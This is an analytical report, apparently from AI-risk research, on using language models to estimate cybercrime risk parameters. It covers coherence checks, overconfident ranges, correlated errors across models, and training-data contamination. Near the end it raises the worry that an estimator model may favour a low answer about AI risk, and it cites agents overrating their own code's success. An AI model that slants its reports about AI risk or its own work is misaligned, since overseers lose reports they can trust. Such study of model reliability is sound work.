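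P(*A*) = P(*A* | *B*) × P(*B*) + P(*A* | not *B*) × P(not *B*) = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36

If the model answers 0.30 when asked directly, its answers are incoherent by 6 percentage points. The check doesn't show which number is wrong. The analyst could restore agreement by raising the direct answer to 0.36, lowering P(*A* | *B*) to 0.45, or lowering P(*B*) to 0.25. Changing all four numbers by the same amount would require a change of at least 2.5 points each.

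Coherence is necessary for accuracy because the true values obey the equation. If the answers don't, at least one is wrong, and in the example at least one must be wrong by 2.5 points or more. An analyst can establish this without knowing anything about cybercrime or waiting for any outcome, which makes the method attractive for latent quantities.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten such rules to forecasts of news events. They counted a failure when the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the rule described above on almost half of the sets of questions. It also failed more than half of the paraphrase checks, in which two questions mean the same thing and should get the same answer.

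Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen newer models on the next day's movements of unnamed stocks. Each model estimated 14 linked probabilities, one per prompt. In a particularly bad case, a model gave a 40.00% chance to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to either of the two, although the first two add up to 78.33%. Someone who could bet at these odds could make a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a profit, by backing the small fall and the small rise separately and betting the same amount against the combination. The payouts would cancel whatever the stock did, leaving a profit of 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

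The best guaranteed profit also measures error. Changing each probability by up to that amount is enough to make the whole set coherent, and no smaller limit would work, so at least one answer must be off by at least that much. The average profit was 0.2 cents per dollar for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 cents for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6 were among the models in between. Random variation between runs was not the main cause of the incoherence, at least for GPT-OSS-120B, which gave identical answers in all five runs 95% of the time.

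Andrews and Sarkar varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B. Irrelevant notes from the person asking, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made the answers less coherent, by a factor of ten in the worst cases. A relevant news headline and instructions to follow a particular forecasting procedure also reduced coherence. SaferAI's prompts contain a biography, a five-stage procedure and remarks about past overconfidence. A study of stock returns can't show whether these elements do similar damage, but removing them one at a time would.

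Asking all 14 questions in one prompt removed almost all of the incoherence. For a risk model, this suggests putting all the capability levels of a factor, or all the rows of a small probability table, into a single prompt. But the answers are then no longer independent, so their agreement is evidence only that the model can keep its numbers consistent.

Coherent estimates can still be false. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the paraphrase check, the check on opposites, and the rule in the worked example. They also built a system that asks related questions and adjusts a model's forecasts to make them more consistent. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the system used, but not reliably more accurate.

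More coherent models tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy. But the most and least coherent models differed by a factor of about 100 in guaranteed profit, while all fifteen Brier scores, which measure forecasting error, lay between 0.197 and 0.216. Paleka and colleagues found that the correlation also depends on the coherence rule being tested. Violations of a rule about the chance that two events both happen had correlations of 0.69 to 0.92 with forecasting error, depending on the data and the measure. For the rule in the worked example, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.77. Better models are probably both more coherent and more accurate, which would produce a correlation even if improving one did not improve the other.

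These checks are weakest for the counts, where the estimator models disagree most, because neither 27 gangs nor 175 breaks a rule of probability. An analyst can create a check by asking a model directly for the number of successful attacks per year and comparing the answer with the product of the separate factors. Opus 4.1's two counts, multiplied by the baseline chance of success, imply about 10,000 successful attacks per year. If its direct estimate under the same assumptions were 1,000, that estimate or at least one of the factors would have to be wrong.

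## Do the stated ranges express real uncertainty?

The stated ranges express real uncertainty only to a limited extent. When language models give ranges for quantities with known values, the true value falls outside far more often than the stated confidence implies. Panels of personas also disagree less than panels of people, and personas running on one model probably share most of its errors. Analysts can use questions with known answers to decide how much to widen the ranges, but this is reliable only if those questions resemble the ones in the risk model.

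### How the spread changes a risk estimate

Suppose two panels give the same median, $400 million, for the yearly harm from a type of attack. One panel's 90% range runs from a third of the median to three times the median, and the other's runs from a tenth to ten times. The table is based on lognormal distributions for both panels, which are symmetrical on a scale of ratios.

| 90% range | Median | Mean | Chance of more than $2 billion |
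|---|---|---|---|
| $133 million to $1.2 billion | $400 million | $500 million | 0.8% |
| $40 million to $4 billion | $400 million | $1.07 billion | 12.5% |

The wider range more than doubles the mean, because very large losses raise it more than very small ones lower it. A regulator who tolerates at most a 5% chance of losses above $2 billion would accept the risk based on the first panel's answers and reject it based on the second's.

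Narrow ranges lowered some of SaferAI's harm estimates. In two of its nine scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms, expected harm with the best AI of autumn 2025 was below the baseline. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The estimator model's rationales included claims that current AI tools would sometimes hinder attackers. The model also often replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the mean.

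A narrower range can lower the mean even when the most likely value rises. The baseline for the number of ransomware actors runs from 1 to 40, with a most likely value of 10 and a mean of 13.5. If the estimator model raised the most likely value to 11 but gave a range from 7 to 15, the mean would fall to 11, and the risk model would use 19% fewer actors than at baseline.

### How often the ranges contain the true value

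Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated range. When Lorenz and Fritz had language models estimate hidden benchmark scores, coverage was between 39% and 80%, depending on the benchmark. These figures do not prove overconfidence, because the models were giving plausible ranges, which Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading as calibrated confidence intervals. But the true value fell outside the range at least a fifth of the time, which makes such ranges a poor basis for a 5% threshold. The models' best guesses in this test were also very good, so the ranges did not need to be wide to contain the true values.

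*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (SaferAI's estimator model), 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, and requested an explicit 95% range for each answer. The share of ranges that contained the true value, called coverage, was between 9% and 44% depending on the model. Larger models had higher coverage, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 43% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 under 10%. More reasoning made the ranges wider but did not significantly improve coverage.

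The low coverage may have causes other than overconfidence. Sonnet 4.5's best guesses were typically off by 80% or more of the true value, so only a very wide range would usually have contained it. The prompts also asked for a "95% confidence interval", which in survey research usually means the margin of sampling error. A model that interpreted the phrase this way would give a narrow range even if its estimate was uncertain. SaferAI avoids this ambiguity by asking for the lowest and highest plausible values.

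*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki et al., 2025) tested small, now old models on questions that call for a rough order of magnitude, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the answer 65% of the time. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges, so the requested confidence made almost no difference. If a model's stated confidence carries so little information, the tails that SaferAI fits from it also carry little.

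Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model considers only some of the possibilities it could infer and treats them as the full set. Asking for a higher confidence level then widens the range only as far as those possibilities extend. This "perception tunnel" would explain the flat coverage, but it is a hypothesis.

### Less disagreement and thinner tails

SaferAI's simulation draws from one panelist at a time, so the spread of a parameter has two sources:

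total variance = average variance within panelists' distributions + variance between panelists' means

A persona panel can understate both. Murray and colleagues found that the personas' estimates, relative to their size, varied less than the experts' did. In the distribution for total harm, the experts' tails grew heavier as the assessed model became more capable, which is reasonable because nobody has yet seen criminals use such an AI. The personas' tails showed no clear pattern.

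The experts' mean harm was also above the 75th percentile of their own distribution, so a minority of very high outcomes dominated the expected loss. In the wider distribution in the table above, the mean is only slightly above the 75th percentile ($1.07 billion compared with $1.03 billion). Such heavy tails may not be correct, because on a panel of nine, a single expert with extreme answers supplies a ninth of the simulated outcomes.

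The experts' own ranges varied in quality. Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average, since someone who disagrees with equally informed colleagues should be less sure. A correlation of 1 would mean that width always rose with distance. The experts' correlations were between 0.08 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges. On average, the personas were even less consistent.

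This is a weak test of both groups. An expert who knows something the others don't is right to give an unusual estimate confidently. Among personas that nearly agree, distance from the average is largely due to chance, so even well-judged ranges might not correlate with it.

Studies of simulated survey respondents have found the same lack of variety. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), language models' answers varied less than people's and used fewer of the available options. On some questions, every simulated person gave the same answer. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues found that models playing security professionals tended to give moderate, generic answers, although the study had only six human experts and used older models such as GPT-4o.

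In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models simulate shoppers in an unpublished 2010 experiment on instant noodles in Korea. The models reproduced the broad differences between experimental conditions reasonably well. But no model matched the human distribution of the number of items bought better than a baseline that ignored the conditions.

### Why five personas are not five experts

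Averaging several estimates reduces error only if the errors differ. If each of *n* panelists has an error with variance *σ*², and any two errors have correlation *r*, the variance of the average error is

*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent errors has variance *σ*² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the panel is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

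| Correlation between errors | Worth of 5 panelists | Worth of 100 panelists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the other 95 panelists add almost nothing.

Researchers can't measure how strongly personas' errors on latent quantities are correlated, because they don't know the errors. A rough calculation suggests the correlation is high. Suppose all the personas on one model share an error with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and each adds a separate error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation is then 36 / (36 + 4), or 0.9, and five personas give about as much information as 1.1 independent opinions. These sizes are roughly in line with Lorenz and Fritz's results, in which the panels missed benchmark scores by about 5 points and personas differed by 2.4 points on the ransomware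 questions. Those two figures come from different tests, so 0.9 is only a rough guide.

There is also some direct evidence that personas add little. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate what share of people would choose each answer in opinion surveys. Simulating sixteen personas was not consistently more accurate than asking the models for the shares directly.

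### Different models share errors too

Using models from several companies should help more, but their errors are also correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models labelled software packages. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three models forecast 568 events that had already resolved. The last column applies the formula above.

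| Study | Number of models | Correlation between errors | Worth in independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Spiro's correlation is inflated because the outcomes were yes or no. If two forecasters correctly give an event a 60% chance and it happens, both are counted as having the same 40-point error. Kohli's figure doesn't have this problem. He estimates that panels of human annotators were worth about twice as many independent votes, and he found that changing the wording or temperature made almost no difference. Step-by-step reasoning made the models' errors slightly more alike.

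The survey study is closer to estimating a risk parameter, because both the models' answers and the true values were percentages. Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. The best model was as accurate as a random sample of 23 people, and the best combination of all sixteen was as accurate as a sample of 25. The errors of GPT and Claude models of similar strength correlated at 0.68 to 0.81. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between two strong models is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

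Language models' errors may become more correlated as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models shared more of their errors.

Combining models can still help. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, learned weights for fifteen models from 160 prediction-market questions and applied them to 94 later ones, where the weighted combination was more accurate than any single model. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace in a forecasting ensemble. It ranked third in accuracy, but its forecasts differed most from the others'. Both studies used questions with known answers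 to find the right combination, but risk analysts have no such answers for latent quantities.

A second model is most useful for revealing uncertainty that the first model's range leaves out. GPT-5.1 estimated that there are 27 ransomware gangs and Opus 4.1 estimated 175, and a range that includes both figures is easier to defend than one centred on either. But even if the two estimates had agreed, both could have been far off.

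### Widening the ranges

Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and the disagreement between models, because discussion makes panelists converge. Their measure of disagreement within a panel fell between rounds from 0.49 to 0.19 for Opus 4.1, from 0.10 to 0.08 for GPT-5.1, and from 0.73 to 0.55 for the human experts. Using first-round answers avoids this drop, but GPT-5.1's panel began with only about a seventh of the experts' disagreement. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that the spread shows where uncertainty is greatest, but not how large it is.

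If the perception-tunnel hypothesis is right, analysts could ask for the same range many times and use the outer bounds from the answers. This would work only if the model considered a different part of its distribution on each run. Repetition would not help with a model that gives nearly the same range every time.

Conformal prediction, which both Hobor and colleagues and Epstein and colleagues use, corrects ranges by their past misses. In Hobor and colleagues' version, the researcher takes *n* questions with known answers and divides each miss by the width of the stated range:

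*s* = |true value − best guess| / width of range

The researcher ranks these ratios from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, the correction *q* is the ratio at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. The corrected range for a new question is the best guess plus or minus *q* times the stated width.

Suppose an analyst has 19 benchmark scores, and the 18th smallest ratio is 1.1. The estimator model gives an attack step a 60% chance of success, with a range from 50% to 70%. That range is 20 points wide, and 1.1 times 20 is 22, so the corrected range is 60% plus or minus 22 points, or 38% to 82%.

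This correction brought coverage close to 95% in most of Hobor and colleagues' tests, but they calculated it separately for each model and dataset, so they tested it only on more questions of the same kind. The method's guarantee holds only if the new question is, in effect, another random draw from the same pool as the known ones. In Lorenz and Fritz's study, coverage varied from 39% to 80% across three security benchmarks, so a correction learned on one might not suit even the other two.

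Counts are a much bigger departure. If the model's best guess is 27 gangs, with a range of 10 to 80, the same correction gives a range of −50 to 104. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end is still well below Opus 4.1's estimate of 175.

Working with ratios removes the negative numbers. Epstein and colleagues do this by correcting orders of magnitude. If past misses showed that ranges should extend by a factor of two at each end, 10 to 80 would become 5 to 160. If the ends are treated as absolute limits, this would raise the mean from 33 to 45.5 gangs without changing the best guess. But that factor can't come from benchmark scores, because they have an upper limit and the number of gangs doesn't.

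Analysts would need to calibrate on past counts of criminal activity instead. The method needs at least 19 known answers for a 95% range and 99 for a 99% range, so the extreme tail is hardest to correct.

Giving a model a few closely related facts may also improve the estimates themselves. In Bang and colleagues' tests on weekly polls, adding twelve other models to the strongest one helped as much as 1.5 extra respondents would. Showing the strongest model the real results of three other questions from the same survey helped as much as 7 extra respondents, and showing it half the survey helped as much as 19. Recent results from other pollsters hardly helped.

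## Could the model be repeating published figures?

GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were probably not repeating the expert answers and benchmark scores that researchers compared their estimates with. Newer models might be, because those answers and many language models' estimates are now public. Contamination means the answer is already in a model's training data or search results. Figures about AI and cybercrime can get there in several ways.

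### How a published figure can reach the model

Benchmark results are the simplest case. Cybench publishes its scores online, so a model trained later may have memorized that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks.

A model's training data may also include experts' estimates of the parameter in question. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. If a newer model gives the same two numbers, we can't tell from the numbers alone whether it estimated them or repeated them from its training data. More such material keeps being published. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, 2026)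 reports a Delphi study of 272 experts.

Industry statistics are harder to trace. Murray and colleagues built their baselines partly from news sites and security vendors, and they found widely different values for the same statistic. They put the yearly damage from cybercrime in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but the article they cite has a figure of $1.2–1.5 trillion in its title. If fifty websites copied a number from one vendor, a careful analyst would count them as a single source, but a language model may give the number more weight with every copy. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, reanalysed an experiment in which researchers had planted copies of test material in a model's training data. One copy raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by about 21 points, and 256 copies by about 40.

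Finally, a model with web search can look up the answer while it works. This is a concern for systems such as the best AI forecasters, but not for the panels in the cyber studies, which worked from question sheets.

Anchoring on a baseline in the prompt is a separate problem from recalling a published figure. If the sheet gives 10 gangs and the model answers 12, the sheet has probably influenced the answer, but the researchers gave the human experts that figure too. In the unclear ransom question, both starting points ($165,000 and $550,000) came from the sheet, so memory doesn't explain the error. Researchers can distinguish anchoring from recall by changing the baseline. If they double it to 20 gangs and the answer roughly doubles, the model is working from the sheet. If the answer stays the same, it may come from somewhere else.

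### Using an estimate and testing an estimator

Contamination can help someone who just wants the best available number. Human experts read the literature before they answer, and a model trained on a careful study should estimate better than one that wasn't.

An analyst who treats the model's answer as a second opinion may be counting a published estimate twice. Suppose a panel puts the number of gangs at 30, and a model that has read the panel's report also answers 30. The analyst still has only one estimate, so the agreement is no reason to narrow the range.

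*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same circularity in forecasting. People began betting in May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that has read the odds can match the crowd's forecast by copying it, so the match is not evidence of the model's own skill.

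### Which comparisons pass a date test?

The usual safeguard is to test a model only on answers published after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end. Lorenz and Fritz give cutoffs of September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for Opus 4.1.

A model's training data may include material from after its stated cutoff. Developers publish cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, and the date may not account for material added in later stages of training. Paleka and colleagues give an example from GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. It normally answered that it knew of no meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that year, but when the prompt stated a cutoff of November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. The only strict limit on the training data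 is the model's release date, which was November 2025 for GPT-5.1 and August 2025 for Opus 4.1.

| Material used in the comparison | First published | After both stated cutoffs? | After both releases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-level study | 2019 | No | No |
| Cybench | August 2024 | No | No |
| Malware pilot | March 2025 | Yes | No |
| BountyBench | May 2025 | Yes | No |
| CyberGym | June 2025 | Yes | No |
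| Ransomware study | December 2025 | Yes | Yes |

The ransomware comparison is therefore the least likely to reflect repeated figures. The models' counts also differed most in this comparison, so GPT-5.1 did not get its 27 gangs, or Opus 4.1 its 175, from the published expert answers. In SaferAI's own comparison, Sonnet 4.5 could not have repeated those answers, because SaferAI ran the model before publishing them.

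The malware pilot came out about six months after GPT-5.1's stated cutoff but only about two months after Opus 4.1's. Paleka and colleagues recommend a buffer of a few months, which leaves little margin for Opus 4.1. However, Opus 4.1's estimates were well above those of both human panels, whereas copying would have produced similar figures.

The sea-level study fails even the lenient test, and Lorenz and Fritz accept that they can't exclude contamination there. The gap between the models' medians and the specialists' makes simple repetition unlikely, but partial memorization of the published figures may have narrowed that gap. Two of the open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, fail the date test on all three benchmarks.

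### Two tests for remembered Cybench scores

Because the first Cybench results are older than both models' cutoffs, Lorenz and Fritz tested GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 for memorisation. They asked each model to state every agent's score without showing it any other scores or descriptions. They also recalculated each model's error in the full task using only agents whose results came out after its cutoff, which left 11 agents for GPT-5.1 and 8 for Opus 4.1.

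| Average error in percentage points | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full task, all 20 agents | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Recall without context, all 20 agents | 18.9 | 13.4 |
| Full task, only agents published after the cutoff | 5.3 | 6.7 |

The recall result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model could remember every score published before its training ended and still have a high average error. Eleven of the 20 scores came out after GPT-5.1's training ended, so it could not have remembered them. The other nine all lie between 5% and 17.5%. If GPT-5.1 had remembered those nine perfectly and guessed 10% for each of the rest, its average error would have been about 18 points, close to what Lorenz and Fritz measured.

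The full task provides better evidence that GPT-5.1 wasn't repeating published scores. If its average error was 4.5 points on all 20 agents and 5.3 on the newer 11, it was about 3.5 on the older nine. Copying those nine scores would have given an error close to zero, and answering 10% for all of them an error of only 2.5 points.

The newer agents' scores range from 17.5% to 93%, so an error of 5.3 points there is impressive, and memory can't explain it if the stated cutoff is right. The models also put these agents in nearly the right order. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.88 for GPT-5.1 and 0.91 for Opus 4.1. But 8 or 11 agents is a small sample, and some of them were released before GPT-5.1.

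These tests are designed to detect remembered scores, so they miss more general knowledge about which models are stronger. A model that was never trained on the Cybench table may still have learned from other sources that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is stronger than Llama 3 70B. The estimates were accurate only when the agents' names were visible. Even an unfamiliar name can help, since a model with no training data about Claude Opus 4.6 can infer from the version number that it is probably better than Opus 4.5.

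The hints in some agents' descriptions can't fully explain the Cybench result, because four of the newest agents had no description. But even if the model used no memorised scores, its result may still depend heavily on knowing how strong the named systems are, and the risk questions don't draw on that knowledge.

### Partial memory

A half-remembered figure can also distort a test. Zhang and Stadie describe the effect with a simple formula, in which *w* is the weight of the remembered answer, from 0 to 1:

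answer = (1 − *w*) × unaided answer + *w* × remembered answer

Suppose a model would have estimated 60 gangs by itself but has some memory of a panel's estimate of 30. If the remembered figure gets a weight *w* of 0.5, the model's estimate is 45. Its distance from the panel falls from 30 to 15, and the squared distance falls by 75%, from 900 to 225. In general, the squared distance falls by a fraction *w*(2 − *w*), so even a weight of 0.3 reduces it by 51%. Measures based on squared error, such as the Brier score, are therefore very sensitive to faint memories. The average gaps in the cyber comparisons are less sensitive because they shrink only in proportion to *w*.

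To test how seeing outcomes in training affects forecasts, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on nearly identical text. For each of 988 forecasting questions, the text included a random number of news-style documents, from 0 to 64, with the outcomes removed for one copy. The copies did equally well on questions with no documents. A single document with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063.

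The improvement was 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of the questions than on the easiest fifth. If risk parameters follow the same pattern, contamination would improve agreement most on counts, where unaided estimates differ most from the experts'. So if a newer model suddenly matched the experts on the number of gangs, that would be a reason to suspect contamination.

The contaminated copy also leaned towards "no" on other questions, because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no". Similarly, a model whose training data included a ransomware study might shift its answers on phishing or espionage, even though the study gives no figures for them.

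Many researchers look for contamination by comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison is inconclusive. They tested five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have seen the outcomes. Four of them still did significantly better on the older of these questions. Models know most about the period just before their cutoff, and this knowledge becomes outdated. A drop in accuracy after the cutoff may therefore have a cause other than contamination, and contamination may be present even without a drop. The Cybench test is reassuring because the error on newer agents was low, not because the rise from 4.5 to 5.3 was small.

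Better comparisons need an outside reference, such as a similar model known to be uncontaminated, or a sudden change exactly at the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie used these methods and found a clear sign of contamination in GPT-5.5, whose advantage dropped abruptly at its December 2025 cutoff. They found no significant contamination in the other leading models at the dates they tested, but they could have missed smaller effects.

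*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that models told to ignore everything after a certain date still used later information, and that structured reasoning reduced this but didn't eliminate it. SaferAI's instruction to treat the date as June 2025 may stop an estimator model from mentioning later events, but it can't be relied on to stop those events from influencing the estimate.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that uses only models whose training cutoff comes before the questions, then searches their reasoning for later facts. The search is difficult because a date after the cutoff may refer to a leaked event or to one that was already scheduled. Larger models also memorise more, so the most capable estimators carry the greatest risk of repeating published figures.

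### Leaks through web search

A model whose training data predates the answer can still find it online. Researchers often try to prevent this by limiting searches to pages from before a certain date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on about 390 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus.

| Share of questions with at least one such page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
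|---|---|---|
| Major information from after the date limit | 71% | 81% |
| The answer itself | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had changed since publication. For a question about North Korean missile tests with a 2021 date limit, Google returned a 2017 database that now listed launches up to 2023. An old article on the same subject had a sidebar with news of a December 2023 launch. Other pages had the wrong date. Omissions can also reveal an answer. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war.

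These leaks improved the forecasts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Its Brier score was 0.11 with pages that leaked major information and 0.24 with clean pages, about the same as answering 50% every time. El Lahib and colleagues ran this test on 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer, so the average effect on all questions would be smaller. They used the same model to identify the leaks and make the forecasts.

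Removing pages with later information doesn't fully solve the problem, because search engines use current information to rank old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. An estimator model that searches for ransomware data from before December 2025 could also find SaferAI's results in an updated page or a sidebar. Searching copies of web pages saved at the right date would be safer, preferably with a search tool that doesn't depend on later data.

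### When newer models have read the studies

Murray and colleagues published their personas, the reasoning of the experts and the language model, a full example of a baseline model, and parameters that Sonnet 4.5 had estimated. SaferAI explained the project and the form of its questions on the forum LessWrong. Lorenz and Fritz then published the medians of 27, 30 and 175 gangs side by side. A model trained on this material could reproduce the experts' answers, or an earlier model's, without making a new estimate.

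The comparisons were possible because the expert estimates were openly published. Lorenz and Fritz looked for studies with individual expert estimates, preferably with written reasons, that had come out after their models' training cutoffs. Only the two SaferAI studies qualified. But a published study can be a clean test only for models that already exist when it comes out, so these two become less useful as tests with each new generation of models.

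The risk is greater for SaferAI's other eight scenarios, which have no human estimates of the effect of AI. Suppose Sonnet 4.5 estimated 20 attackers for one of them, and a newer model would estimate 50 without having seen that figure. If the newer model has read the old figure and gives it a weight of 0.8, it will estimate 26. An analyst who sees 20 and 26 may conclude that two models from different years agree, although their independent estimates differ by a factor of 2.5. If the analyst publishes 26 as well, the next model will encounter two figures that seem to support each other.

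A later model could also learn known errors from published estimates as if they were findings. For example, Sonnet 4.5 gave narrow ranges that helped push expected harm below the baseline in two scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but people who copy a table can easily leave that warning out. Anyone who republishes these estimates should state which model made them and when, so that later analysts can at least recognise repeats.

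### A test with sealed answers

Researchers could get a clean comparison by keeping the human answers secret until the model has finished. The test would work as follows:

1. The organisers write a new attack scenario with its own baseline, and use unpublished tasks to define the capability levels. SaferAI's eight remaining scenarios are unsuitable because model-made estimates for them are already public.
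2. Two separate groups of experts answer the questions without help from language models. The gap between the groups shows how much disagreement is normal.
3. The organisers store the answers offline and publish a cryptographic hash of the file. This is a short code that doesn't reveal the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them.
4. They fix the model version, the prompts, the number of runs and the measure of agreement in advance, and switch off web search.
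5. They run the model, publish its estimates, and only then open the experts' file.

They should also score a simple rule, such as raising the baseline by the same amount at each capability level, and require the model to beat it.

A new scenario doesn't remove every trace of the old ones, because a model may have absorbed general habits from the published studies. Adding an older model and a published scenario would help to measure this. Suppose the average gaps between the models and the experts were as follows:

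| | Published scenario | Sealed scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, released before publication | 40% | 45% |
| Newer model | 10% | 35% |

The newer model improved by 30 percentage points on the published scenario but by only 10 on the sealed one. If better reasoning helped equally on both, the other 20 points probably come from answers in the newer model's training data. Zhang and Stadie use the same logic when they compare a suspect model with a clean one, and they warn that using too weak a control model overstates the contamination. The older model should therefore be reasonably close to the newer one in ability.

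A panel mainly requires the experts' time. Organisers could use one panel's answers for longer by having it answer several scenarios and opening only one file for each new generation of models.

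## Is it circular for AI to estimate the risk from AI?

Using a language model to estimate the risk from AI can seem circular even if the model copies no published figures, because an AI system is still judging how dangerous AI systems are. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call this problem "epistemic circularity" in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report that draws on a workshop of 22 experts. They point out that the tools making the estimates are built on the same architectures as the systems under assessment. They want more validation and human oversight, but they don't conclude that analysts should stop using language models.

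The objection combines four claims:

- The estimate assumes what it is supposed to show.
- Language models misjudge what systems like themselves can do.
- Researchers use language models at several stages of a study, so one error can pass through all of them.
- The estimator model, or the company that trained it, has an interest in a low answer.

The objection that using AI to estimate AI risk assumes the answer is mostly wrong. The other objections describe real sources of error, and correcting one may not correct another.

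### Assuming the answer

An argument is circular if its conclusion is also one of its premises. Suppose an estimator model estimates that 20 gangs would use a certain attack, and an analyst accepts that figure because the model has been accurate on similar questions. The estimate may be wrong, but the analyst's argument doesn't assume its conclusion. Similarly, a criminologist's estimate of how many people will commit crimes isn't circular just because the criminologist is a person.

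This holds even if the estimator model and the assessed model are the same. SaferAI came close to that case. Its estimator model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Murray and colleagues represented the best AI of the time with a Cybench score of 55%, which was also Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But that score came from running the model on the tasks rather than from asking the model how good it was.

An argument for trusting the estimator model can be circular. The philosopher William Alston examined such arguments in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). They defend the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from the same source (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Circularity*). For example, a man who concludes that his eyesight is good by reading an eye chart and then looking at the printed answers has relied on his eyesight twice.

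Alston was fairly optimistic about such arguments, because he thought there was no other way to show that perception or memory is reliable. That defence gives little support to circular tests of language models, because analysts can check a model against benchmark scores and resolved forecasts instead. A circular test also can't separate good sources from bad ones, since a model that overrates everything it writes will overrate its own estimates too. Lorenz and Fritz's hidden-score test avoids the circularity of asking Sonnet 4.5 whether its own estimates look sensible, because the true scores come from outside the estimator model.

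### Judging what similar systems can do

In its questions, SaferAI tells the estimator model which benchmark task the assessed model can solve, so the estimator doesn't have to predict that. But the estimator still has to judge what else such an AI could do, and it would get this wrong if it had a distorted view of AI systems.

There is good evidence of distortion. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 100 programming tasks that required substantial changes to existing software. A second agent running on the same model then reviewed each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

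| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Predictions made before any work began were no more modest in Gemini's case, where they averaged 99%.

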